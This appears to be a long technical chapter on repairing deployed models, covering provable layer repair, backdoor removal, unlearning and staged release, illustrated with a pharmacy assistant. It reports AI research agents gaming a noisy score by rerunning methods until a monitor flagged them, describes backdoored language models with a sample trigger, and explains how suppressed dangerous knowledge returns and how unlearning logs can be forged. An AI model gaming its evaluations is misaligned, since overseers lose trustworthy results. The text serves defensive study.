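*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes how to calculate the smallest change to one layer that makes the network's output meet a given condition for each input in a list. For example, the condition might be that the score for "stop sign" exceeds every other score by at least 0.1.

The obstacle is that changing a layer can switch later neurons on or off, which makes the output a complicated function of the change. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by running two copies of the network. One keeps the old weights and decides which neurons are on. The other uses those decisions, and only its weights change. For a given input x, the output is then exactly

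N′(x) = N(x) + J(x)Δ

where Δ lists the changes to the layer's weights and J(x) is a table of fixed numbers that the program can compute. Every condition becomes a linear inequality in Δ. Finding the smallest Δ that satisfies them all is a linear program, a standard type of problem that existing software solves reliably.

A small example has two adjustable weights, with changes δ₁ and δ₂. On a misread stop sign, the right label trails by 0.4 and must lead by 0.1. On a second picture, which the network gets right, the correct label leads by 0.2 and must keep a lead of 0.1:

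−0.4 + 2δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 0.1

0.2 − δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 0.1

With only the first condition, the smallest repair is δ₁ = 0.25, but it would make the network misclassify the second picture. With both conditions, the smallest total change is δ₁ = 0.2 and δ₂ = 0.1, which leaves both leads at exactly 0.1.

If the program finds a solution, every listed input meets its condition, and the change is the smallest that works in that layer, by the chosen measure of size. If there is no solution, no change to that layer of the two-part network can repair all the inputs at once, and the engineers can try another layer. For networks built from simple on-off neurons, the method can also cover whole regions of inputs. It divides each region into pieces on which the network is linear and imposes the condition at their corners, which ensures that every point in each piece meets it too. The number of pieces grows quickly, so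 this is practical mainly for lines and flat two-dimensional regions.

Inputs outside the list have no protection. A small change to the weights often causes only a small change in behaviour, but the engineers have to measure whether it did. They can add cases the model already gets right to the list, as with the second picture, so that the patch keeps them correct, but each addition makes the problem larger and may make it unsolvable.

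The original experiments included an image classifier with about 730,000 parameters. In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao and co-authors (2023) removed the need for a second copy and corrected errors on individual pictures in much larger classifiers, including VGG19, which has about 144 million parameters. The language model behind the pharmacy's assistant is far larger still. The chain could use the method on its small classifier for medical questions by listing the numerical form of each question the classifier gets wrong, but the repair might not cover a new wording.

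### Removing a backdoor from one report

In June 2026, Gao and colleagues published Patcher, a fine-tuning method for removing backdoors. They consider backdoors whose trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

The defender has the model's weights, one reported prompt with its unsafe reply, and a small set of clean examples (150 harmless and 150 harmful requests in the main experiments). The defender can't see the poisoned training data and doesn't know whether the report involves a backdoor. The attacker can add training examples but can't control the training procedure.

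Patcher first calculates how strongly each token of the reported prompt affects the probability of the unsafe reply. A simple clustering program then separates the tokens with strong effects from those with weak effects, and Patcher treats the strong group as the suspected trigger. In the main tests on Llama, this method found at least 90 percent of the true trigger tokens, and 81 to 91 percent of the tokens it selected belonged to the trigger.

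The defender then inserts the suspected trigger at random positions in the harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them, with and without the trigger. Two more loss terms penalise changes to the model's output probabilities, one on harmless requests and the other on harmful requests without the trigger.

Gao and colleagues tested five kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B. On Llama, the attacks succeeded 91 to 99 percent of the time before the repair and at most 5 percent afterwards. Accuracy on four ordinary tasks fell by up to five percentage points, though most drops were closer to two. Results were similar on a 32-billion-parameter model.

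Both the training examples that contain the trigger and the two penalties matter. Without those examples, the attacks still succeeded at least 88 percent of the time. When the team trained on refusals without the penalties, the backdoor disappeared, but accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive or negative fell to 49 percent, about what guessing would achieve. With the penalties, the repaired model scored 92 to 94 percent. An owner who measured only how often attacks succeeded would have rated the two versions about equally.

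Patcher also worked against attacks designed to defeat it, including one with a trigger defined by a scenario instead of a phrase. A model with two separate triggers needed two rounds of repair. These results are encouraging, but the same researchers designed both the defence and the attacks. Most of the main experiments used the same trigger phrase, "Current year: 2026", and poisoned half of the fine-tuning data. Other language models judged whether replies were unsafe, and no human checked their judgements.

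The method's theoretical guarantee is much weaker than that of a provable repair. If the average refusal loss ends at 0.05, the model gives the preset refusal with an average probability of at least e^−0.05, or 95 percent, on the harmful examples used for patching. This bound does not cover new requests or a second, unreported trigger. Patcher also assumes that refusing is the right response. If a backdoor made the pharmacy's assistant give careless answers about doses, teaching it to refuse questions about medicines would make it useless to customers.

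### Letting AI agents search for a repair

Much of the work in these repairs is trial and error. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned this work to agents running Claude Opus 4.8 in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August. The ten target failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealed uncertainty. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. They could not use test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

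Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The score on each was the share of the gap closed:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents worked to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 percent on another, the geometric mean is 40 percent, compared with an ordinary average of 50 percent. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall, which discourages fixes that work on only one kind of question.

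To measure side effects, Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95 percent confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's on any of the three tests. This rule is lenient because, with 500 questions and an original score of 60 percent, each interval would extend about four points either way, so a method could lower the score by eight points and still pass. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the methods may have harmed abilities they didn't measure.

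According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the failures in nearly all simulated conversations with an automated auditor. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

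The comparison with human researchers is only a rough one. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to write down a method, and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't see results and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also inflates the agents' figure. If 150 methods were equally good and chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of three points, the winner would look about eight points better than it was. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison.

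Some agents tried to exploit that noise by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. A monitoring program identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, 26 of which involved such reruns. None of the methods the study reports came from those 39 attempts.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet been through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on about 2,400 examples, scored 65 percent in the automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This time the rules also excluded methods that worsened any of the ten failures, made the model refuse more harmless requests or made it better at recognising tests.

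For the syrup fault, the pharmacy's provider could run a similar search, because the leaflets provide a clear measure of success. It would need to keep some syrup questions hidden from the agents and add tests for adult doses and other behavior the chain wants to keep. It would also have to repeat all these tests after each later round of training, since Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs survive extensive training on other tasks.

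## Removing the influence of training data

If a pharmacy chain deletes a customer's conversations from its database at her request, they may still influence the replies of an assistant that its provider fine-tuned on them. Machine unlearning aims to produce a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on that data. The provider can retrain the model without the conversations, which removes their influence completely but takes a lot of compute. Adjusting the existing weights takes less compute, but it is harder to show that the influence is gone. Developers also use "unlearning" to mean removing poisoned data or suppressing dangerous knowledge, and a method that works for one of these purposes can fail at the others.

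### Three aims with one name

| Aim | Pharmacy example | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Honouring a deletion request | A customer withdraws her old conversations. | The provider could just as easily have produced the model without them. |
| Removing poisoned data | Someone slipped false doses into 50 training conversations. | The false doses no longer appear, and other answers are as good as before. |
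| Suppressing dangerous knowledge | The assistant can explain how to make an illegal drug from a cold medicine. | People can't get the explanation, even by rewording the question or training the model further. |

A deletion request applies to the data used to train a model, so a provider can honour it even if the model's answers don't change. If a customer asks for the influence of her conversations about hay fever to be removed, and thousands of other customers also asked about hay fever in May, the assistant may answer such questions exactly as before. Merely making the assistant refuse to mention her name would not remove the influence of her conversations. Removing dangerous knowledge does require changing what the model can output, and deleting one document achieves little if the model learned the same facts from a hundred others.

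Researchers disagree about how thoroughly poisoned data needs to be removed. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) considered their guarantee for deletion requests far stricter than necessary for poisoning, where the model's owner only has to undo the loss of accuracy. In a survey two years later, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, including several from the earlier paper, thought instead that poisoned data might require complete retraining, while reducing privacy leaks might be enough for a deletion request.

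The answer probably depends on the type of poisoning. A few wrong labels may do little harm once the model has seen enough correct ones, but a backdoor can survive without affecting accuracy on ordinary inputs. The owner also has to find the poisoned records before removing them. Perfectly removing 40 of the 50 planted conversations could still leave the false doses in place.

### Retraining one shard at a time

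The simplest exact method is to train the model again from the beginning without the deleted record. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the cost with a method called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. The owner divides the training data at random into shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. The owner trains a separate model on each shard, and these models exchange no information during training.
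3. Within each shard, the owner adds the data one slice at a time and saves the weights before each new slice.
4. In use, all the models answer each question, and software takes a majority vote or averages their probabilities.

With 20 shards, a single deletion affects one model, so the owner retrains on about a twentieth of the data. If 20 random deletion requests arrive together, some will fall in the same shard. The chance that a given shard escapes one request is 0.95, and the chance that it escapes all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

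20(1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 12.8

Handling 20 deletion requests in one batch takes 64 percent of the work of full retraining. With 60 requests, the figure rises to 95 percent, which fits the team's finding that the advantage over full retraining disappears once requests exceed about three times the number of shards. Handling the 20 requests separately would take 20 retrainings of one shard each, as much work as full retraining. Batching requests saves work, but customers wait longer for the deletion.

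Slicing saves less retraining than sharding. Suppose a shard has four slices and the owner trains for the same number of passes through the data after adding each one. Deleting a record from the last slice requires repeating 40 percent of the shard's training, while deleting one from the first requires repeating all of it. The average is 75 percent, and it stays above two thirds however many slices there are. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the owner also has to store 1,000 sets of weights and destroy any trained on the deleted record.

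Small shards can also make the models less accurate. Bourtoule and colleagues ran tests with 20 shards and 50 slices. On shopping records, they handled eight requests 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and on pictures of house numbers, they handled 18 requests 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both tests. On ImageNet, handling 39 requests was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of pictures whose right label was among the model's five best guesses fell by 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on public pictures helped considerably. In a test with ten shards, the share of pictures whose top guess was right fell by about four points.

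The pharmacy's provider could apply SISA to the fine-tuning alone, producing 20 versions of the same base model. After a deletion, it could claim that no version in service was fine-tuned on the customer's conversations. The claim wouldn't cover text about her in the base model's training data. Running all 20 versions for every reply would also be expensive, even if nobody asked for a deletion. If so many customers withdraw their data that the rest can't support a useful model, Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest the owner consider retiring the model.

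### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, allow a small difference from retraining but put a strict limit on it. Let A be the training procedure, D the data, x the record to delete and M the removal procedure. Removal is ε-certified if, for every dataset, every record in it and every set T of possible models,

e^−ε ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D without x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε

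The numerator is the probability of getting a model in T by training on all the data and then removing x. The denominator is the probability of getting one by training without x. If ε is zero, as with SISA, the two procedures are indistinguishable. A differentially private model meets the condition without a removal step but usually loses more accuracy.

The definition compares probabilities because weights can be very close to the retrained ones and still reveal the deleted record. Guo and colleagues give the example of a simple model in which each record affects only its own weight. Without the record, that weight would be exactly zero. A removal method that shrinks it to 0.001 has almost reproduced the retrained model, but anyone who sees the 0.001 can tell that the record was in the training data.

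Their removal method uses the Hessian, a table of how quickly the slopes of the loss change as the weights move. At the end of training, the slopes from all the records cancel out. Removing one record leaves a slope, so the old weights are no longer at the lowest point. The method estimates where the new lowest point is and moves there in one step:

w(new) = w(old) + H⁻¹Δ

Δ is the deleted record's contribution to the slope of the loss, and H is the Hessian for the remaining data. For example, suppose a model with one weight predicts the average of 2, 3, 4 and 11, using half the squared error as its loss. Training gives a weight of 5. To delete the 11, the owner calculates Δ = 5 − 11 = −6. Each remaining number contributes 1 to H, so H = 3 and the new weight is 5 − 6/3 = 3, which is exactly the average of 2, 3 and 4.

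The step is exact here because squared error has constant curvature. For most other losses, the curvature changes along the step, leaving a small slope that could reveal something about the deleted record. Guo and colleagues hide this slope by adding a random term to the loss during the original training. The noise can hide only a limited amount of slope. Each deletion adds to a calculated bound on the leftover slope, and when the bound exceeds that limit, the owner must retrain from scratch.

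In one experiment, the team trained linear classifiers to recognise types of scene, using features extracted from pictures by a separate network. The classifiers supported more than 10,000 deletions before they needed retraining. Supporting this many deletions reduced accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 percent. Each removal took about half a second, compared with about two minutes for retraining. The guarantee covered only the final linear layer, because the team assumed that nobody would ask to delete the public pictures used to train the feature extractor. The pharmacy could build its small classifier for medical questions this way and make a certified claim about the removal of its customers' records.

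### Why the guarantee hasn't reached large language models

The original proof needs a convex loss, which has a single lowest point. A neural network's loss has many valleys, and retraining without one record might end in a different valley, so a step to the bottom of the current valley doesn't necessarily approximate retraining. Guo and colleagues listed models with non-convex losses as unsupported.

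The Hessian is also far too large. It has one row and one column for every weight, so a model with 7 billion weights would need a table with 49 billion billion entries. *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (2024) found that trained networks also tend to have degenerate Hessians, which means the loss is flat in some directions and the calculation has no unique answer.

Researchers have since extended certified removal to some neural networks. One approach returns to an earlier saved state and continues training without the deleted data, while another adds noise during further fine-tuning. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) describes checking its assumptions for transformers, the design behind today's language models, as an open challenge. According to *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), many certified methods impose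 conditions on the original training. A company that builds on someone else's model can't go back and meet those conditions.

Even when a proof exists, real deletion requests may not meet its assumptions. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines how Hessian-based guarantees weaken when the deleted records aren't a random sample. After a publicized data leak at one of the pharmacy's branches, for example, many of that branch's customers might withdraw their data at once, and the remaining data would no longer resemble the original.

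For language models, developers therefore mostly use methods without a guarantee. The most direct is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step to make the unwanted text less likely:

w(new) = w(old) + η · ∂L/∂w

Because the loss has no upper limit, too many of these steps can ruin the model's other replies. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) names negative preference optimisation as another common choice. This method makes smaller changes to the model as the unwanted text becomes less likely.

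### Checking that a deletion took place

The customer may want proof that the provider kept its promise. Without access to the provider's systems, she could try a membership test, which treats a model's unusually high confidence on a record as a sign that the model was trained on it. Suppose the test detects 10 percent of training records and wrongly flags 1 percent of others. If she thinks there is an even chance that the provider ignored her request, a negative result lowers that chance only to about 48 percent.

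A positive result is also ambiguous, because other customers may have had very similar conversations. And the provider can filter the replies a customer sees without changing the model. Some schemes let customers plant a trigger in their own data, request its deletion and then check whether the trigger still works, but *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) cites research showing that a dishonest provider can game these schemes.

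An auditor inside the company can check the procedure instead. With SISA, the auditor finds the shard and slice that held the conversations, confirms that retraining started from weights saved before training on that slice, and checks that the new training file doesn't contain the conversations. The hash of the new weights should match the hash of the weights in service. For a method that adjusts the weights directly, the auditor also needs evidence that the method works.

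Sarmasarkar and colleagues provide a way to get such evidence. Their auditor divides some of the training data into batches, picks half of them at random and trains a model on that half plus the data to be kept. The auditor then runs the unlearning method on the chosen half and tries to guess from the resulting model which batches were in it. With 20 batches, random guessing would get ten right on average. If the auditor does much better over repeated runs, a statistical test converts the score into a lower bound on ε.

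The team tested this on small images and Shakespeare's text. Methods with proven guarantees gave very small bounds, consistent with those guarantees. Methods without a proof, including gradient ascent, a Hessian-based method and further training on only the remaining data, did badly. Their bounds were often above 50, and e⁵⁰ is about five billion trillion, so these methods do not closely imitate retraining.

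The audit gives only a lower bound on ε, and the true value may be higher, so it can disprove a claim but can't confirm one. The auditor must also run many rounds of training on data they choose, and know the starting weights and the order of the data. An outsider with access only to a chat window can't meet these requirements, and even the provider could hardly afford that much training for a large language model.

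Deletion can also expose the person who asked for it. Sarmasarkar and colleagues mention attacks that infer or reconstruct deleted records by comparing the model before and after unlearning. If the provider keeps both versions available, that person may have less privacy than if they had never asked.

### The same weights with or without the data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that nobody can establish from a model's weights alone that it has unlearned data, even with full access to them. Many earlier methods counted as successful if the weights ended up close to those of a retrained model. Their argument against this criterion starts from the fact that each training step uses only the average effect of a batch.

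Suppose the customer's record would move a weight by 1 and another record in the batch would move it by 3. Training on the batch moves the weight by the average, 2. A different batch, with two records that would each move the weight by 2, produces the same step. An owner can therefore edit the training log, replacing each batch that contains the customer's record with one that has nearly the same effect. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The edited log describes a plausible way to reach the existing weights without her data, although the owner hasn't changed the model.

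Under the definition based on weights, the owner has now unlearned the record by doing nothing. The training log can't show whether the record was removed either, because the owner wrote it and knows every step that needs replacing. The team concludes that unlearning must be defined as carrying out a particular procedure, and that outsiders must check that the owner did so. On this view, the provider can claim to have followed an audited deletion procedure, but it can't use the weights to prove that the model has forgotten anyone.

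To show that forging is practical, the team tried it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They drew random batches without the chosen record and kept the batch whose effect was closest to that of the original step. With batches of 1,000 pictures, the resulting weights differed from the recorded ones by about one millionth. An auditor has to tolerate small differences because computers round numbers differently, so a forged step may pass the audit.

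*The Measure of Deception* (2025) disputes how serious the threat is. It proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, a data point drawn at random rather than engineered has a vanishingly small chance of working as a forgery. The disagreement seems to be partly about how close a match the auditor demands, since closer matches are harder to forge. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs of unlearning that defend against two known forging methods, one of which exploits the owner's control over which records go into each batch.

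There is also less reason to worry about the customer's privacy in these cases, because if other people's records can reproduce every step that used hers, the model probably contains little specific to her. Thudi and colleagues call this "seemingly a strong privacy-like statement", though they don't offer it as a formal guarantee. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that definitions based on retraining are generally impossible to audit, and proposes testing whether the model's outputs are statistically independent of the deleted information. That might satisfy a customer worried about leaks, but not one who objects to the company having used her data at all.

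### Whether suppressed knowledge comes back

Dangerous knowledge needs to be hard to recover once it has been removed from a model, but further training often restores it quickly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a model treated with RMU, a widely used method that disrupts a model's internal activity on dangerous text. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on 13 million tokens of the unwanted material, the model predicted that material as well as a model that had never undergone removal.

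The knowledge probably comes back so fast because unlearning doesn't remove most of it. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's internal activity before and after unlearning and found very little change in the first two thirds of the layers. The differences were mainly in the later layers, close to the output. Unlearning had apparently changed what the model does with the information but left most of it in place.

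An attacker may be able to recover removed knowledge without training the model. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found that many unlearning methods failed once the user asked the model to correct itself or referred to earlier conversation. Tests with a single question can therefore greatly overestimate forgetting. However, the study used only multiple-choice questions and two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), which proposes a new unlearning method, also warns that standard prompts may miss remaining knowledge, and tests its own model with other languages and role-play.

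Stronger unlearning resists these attacks better but does more damage to the model's general abilities. In *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026), attacks succeeded 8.8 percent of the time against the most resistant method, but the average score of the model unlearned with that method dropped to 35 on two general benchmarks.

### Filtering the data before training

Developers can avoid the problem by never teaching the model the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their filter works in two stages. A keyword list passes any document with fewer than two suspicious terms, which is about 92 percent of them. A small language model then reads the rest and decides which to remove. The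 filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. (In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document that the keyword list had caught.)

The filtered models knew much less about the subject, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted fine-tuning for 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of the dangerous text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this was more than ten times as much as the best post-training methods could withstand.

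The advantage was smaller in *Beyond Data Filtering*, where a strictly filtered model regained the missing knowledge after 350 steps and 92 million tokens, about seven times as many as the model treated with RMU needed. The two studies used different models, data and measures of recovery, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Both suggest that recovering filtered knowledge takes considerably more training, but neither shows that filtering makes recovery impossible.

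Filtering also has limits that fine-tuning tests don't reveal. A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for example through a search tool. The pharmacy's assistant relies on the same ability when it quotes a leaflet that was never in its training data. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also fairly weak. The team trained the unfiltered one only until it correctly answered half of the four-option questions on the subject, where guessing would get a quarter right. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology that remains in its training data.

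Filtering training data can't fix a model already in service unless the owner is willing to train a new one. Defenders of unlearning can fairly argue that it is still worth using in the meantime. Customers of a hosted assistant can't fine-tune its weights unless the provider lets them, so the quick recovery after 50 steps matters mainly for released weights. An attacker who already has 13 million tokens of dangerous text may also have less need of the model. However, undoing unlearning doesn't always require dangerous text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* examines cases where harmless training data revives forgotten material, and identifies similar sentence structure as an important cause.

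Developers can also prepare for removal during training. *Beyond Data Filtering* tested a method that steers dangerous knowledge into a chosen set of weights, which the developer can later delete. After the deletion, the model took as long to recover the knowledge as one trained on strictly filtered data, though it did somewhat worse on general text.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining defences. They found that circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, complements filtering by making it harder to use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. But none of their defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then gave it the relevant documents. If the pharmacy's provider uses unlearning to suppress the recipe for the illegal drug, it should keep its output filter running and repeat the extraction tests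 after every later round of fine-tuning, even rounds unrelated to drugs.

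## Testing a patch and releasing it in stages

Suppose the provider sends the pharmacy chain a fine-tuned model that should no longer give the wrong syrup volume. The chain keeps its filter running for customers while its engineers privately test the new model without the filter. They need to know whether the fix works for wordings the provider never trained on, and what else the new weights changed. Some problems may appear only with real customers, so the chain also releases the new version gradually.

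| Step | What the chain does | What would stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the fault | Runs the saved faulty version on the syrup questions | The faulty version passes, so the test no longer detects the fault. |
| Test the repair | Asks about the syrup in wordings the provider has never seen | The new version still gives wrong volumes. |
| Rerun the old tests | Repeats the tests for dosing, privacy and every earlier fault | An old fault has come back. |
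| Compare the versions | Gives both versions the same cases and reads every reply that got worse | One of the new errors could harm somebody. |
| Release to a few customers | Sends a small share of traffic to the new version | The new version reaches a limit the chain set in advance. |
| Expand or roll back | Raises the share in steps, or returns everyone to the old version | A later step reveals a fault that the smaller ones missed. |

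The faulty version gave the wrong volume in about 20 percent of attempts, so the new version could give a handful of right answers even if the fault remained. By the rule of three, the engineers need about 300 attempts without an error to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. They should write the new wordings themselves and keep them from the provider, because a model can learn to pass a test that its developer has seen.

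### Counting the cases that broke

Suppose the engineers have 1,000 test cases. The old version passes 900 of them and the new one passes 920.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 870 | 30 |
| **Old version wrong** | 50 | 50 |

Accuracy has risen by two percentage points. The update fixed 50 cases and broke 30 that used to work, which researchers call negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong:

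negative flip rate = 30/1,000 = 3%

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, instead divide the number of flips by the number of cases the old version got right, which gives 30/900, or 3.3 percent. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also divides the flip rate by the new version's error rate, because the flip rate can never exceed that error rate and so is always low for a very accurate model. Here the result is 3/8, so more than a third of the new version's errors are ones that customers didn't have before.

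The engineers can use McNemar's test to check whether the gain in accuracy is more than luck. The test ignores the 920 cases in which both versions were right or both were wrong. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 80 cases would be as likely to be a fix as a break. The statistic is

(50 − 30)²/80 = 5

A value of 5 or more would occur by chance about 2.5 percent of the time, so the improvement is probably real. If the engineers had tested each version on a separate set of 1,000 cases and got the same scores, a two-point gap would occur by chance about 12 percent of the time. Using the same cases for both versions ensures that neither gets an easier set.

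The same gain in accuracy can come from very different updates:

| Cases fixed | Cases broken | Gain in accuracy | Negative flip rate | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 2 points | 0% | 20 |
| 50 | 30 | 2 points | 3% | 5 |
| 100 | 80 | 2 points | 8% | 2.2 |

McNemar's test doesn't measure how serious each error is. If 29 of the 30 broken cases are clumsy greetings and one is a double dose for a child, the chain shouldn't release the update. An engineer can read all 30 replies in an hour. The chain should decide beforehand which kinds of new error it will accept.

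### Questions that sometimes pass and sometimes fail

A language model chooses its words partly by chance, so it can produce apparent flips without any update. If a model answers a question correctly 90 percent of the time and engineers run it twice, the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent. On a set of such questions, the model would show a negative flip rate of 9 percent when compared with itself. Engineers should run the old version twice to measure these chance flips before attributing flips to the update. McNemar's test is less affected, because chance produces about as many fixes as breaks.

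In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 300 tests of following instructions exactly. They asked each question 50 times and counted performance on it as reliably worse if the share of right answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant.

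| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

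Every upgrade made the model reliably worse on some questions, even where its average score rose. When Xu and Wu randomly swapped the version labels 1,000 times, they found almost no reliable changes, so these differences aren't noise. However, they chose tests on which the models sometimes failed, so an owner whose questions are mostly easy should expect reliable declines on a smaller share of them. The figures also aren't ordinary negative flip rates, because they can include questions that the model answers correctly less often than before but still usually gets right.

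Most of the drop in the last row came from small formatting errors. When Xu and Wu used a looser scoring rule that ignored them, the drop shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04. A customer might not notice such errors in a reply. But if the pharmacy's app uses a program to find the dose in each reply and compare it with the leaflet, an unexpected format could stop this safety check from working.

Xu and Wu also checked what they would have found by asking each question once. Across all comparisons, including a direct upgrade from GPT-5.4 to Sol, there were 202 cases where answers to a question got reliably worse. The single runs showed a right answer followed by a wrong one in only 87 of them. They produced 175 such flips, so about half were not reliable declines, and in eight cases the answers had reliably improved.

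Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found something similar when testing two small Llama models ten times on each question. A single run of each model missed 42 percent of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were not reliable. These percentages are approximate because the paper gives two different totals for the reliable changes in this pair, 426 and 591. The newer Llama improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, which wasn't visible in its higher overall score.

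The pharmacy should choose its most important cases in advance, such as children's doses, and run all of them many times on both versions. In Xu and Wu's data, running every test once and repeating only the cases that flipped would have missed more than half of the reliable declines.

### Predicting which cases will break

If an owner could predict which requests the new version would get wrong, they could send those to the old one. Sheng and Lu tested this idea on six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tried several warning signs, including the new model's confidence and how much its word probabilities differed from the old model's. Low confidence was the best predictor of errors on multiple-choice questions, while differences between the versions helped more often with harder mathematics and with code.

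Prediction was also much harder under realistic conditions. On one multiple-choice test, Sheng and Lu first looked only at questions they knew the old model had answered correctly. The new model's confidence then ranked a broken case as riskier than an unbroken one 82 to 85 percent of the time. In service, nobody knows which questions the old model would get right. When the researchers included all the questions, the figure fell to between 59 and 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

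They then sent the riskiest 10 percent of requests back to the old model. In the best case they highlight, this caught 29 percent of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, but that test had at most 17 flips. In another case, it caught 31 percent of the flips without a clear overall gain, because the old model got other questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. For the syrup, a fixed rule that sends parents to a pharmacist is more dependable.

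### Training the new version to break less

Developers can also try to prevent flips during training. Most methods train the new model to imitate the old one on inputs the old one got right. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) instead mixes the old and new models' weights, much like the mixing described earlier to limit damage from fine-tuning.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) deals with image classifiers that have to learn new categories. A picture that the old model clearly classified as "cat" may end up close to the boundary with a new category such as "lynx". During training, developers add a fixed bonus to the scores of the new categories only, so the model has to learn to separate the old ones by a wider margin. They remove the bonus when the model goes into use. The bonus alone would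 leave the new categories poorly learned, so developers also train the model to match correct predictions from the old model and from a new one trained in the ordinary way.

On ImageNet, one version of the method reduced the negative flip rate from 9.2 to 6.1 percent with almost no change in overall error. On a smaller image dataset, the rate fell from 14.0 to 9.3 percent. Both reductions are useful, but about two thirds of the negative flips remained.

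For language models, *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) trains a small add-on to the new model. The add-on learns from an ordinary fine-tuned copy of the new model when the model in training predicts the next token correctly, and from the old model when it doesn't. In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the negative flip rate on an everyday language understanding test fell from 10.3 to 6.1 percent, and accuracy rose from 73 to 80 percent. The method helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one. In one such update it slightly increased the flips, and in another it lowered accuracy by three points. These models are now several years old, and the method doesn't handle updates that change how a model splits text into tokens.

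Imitating the old version after a repair also risks copying the fault. Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method could pass on the old model's biases. To use the method, the pharmacy's provider would have to leave out the syrup questions, or the new model might learn the wrong volumes again.

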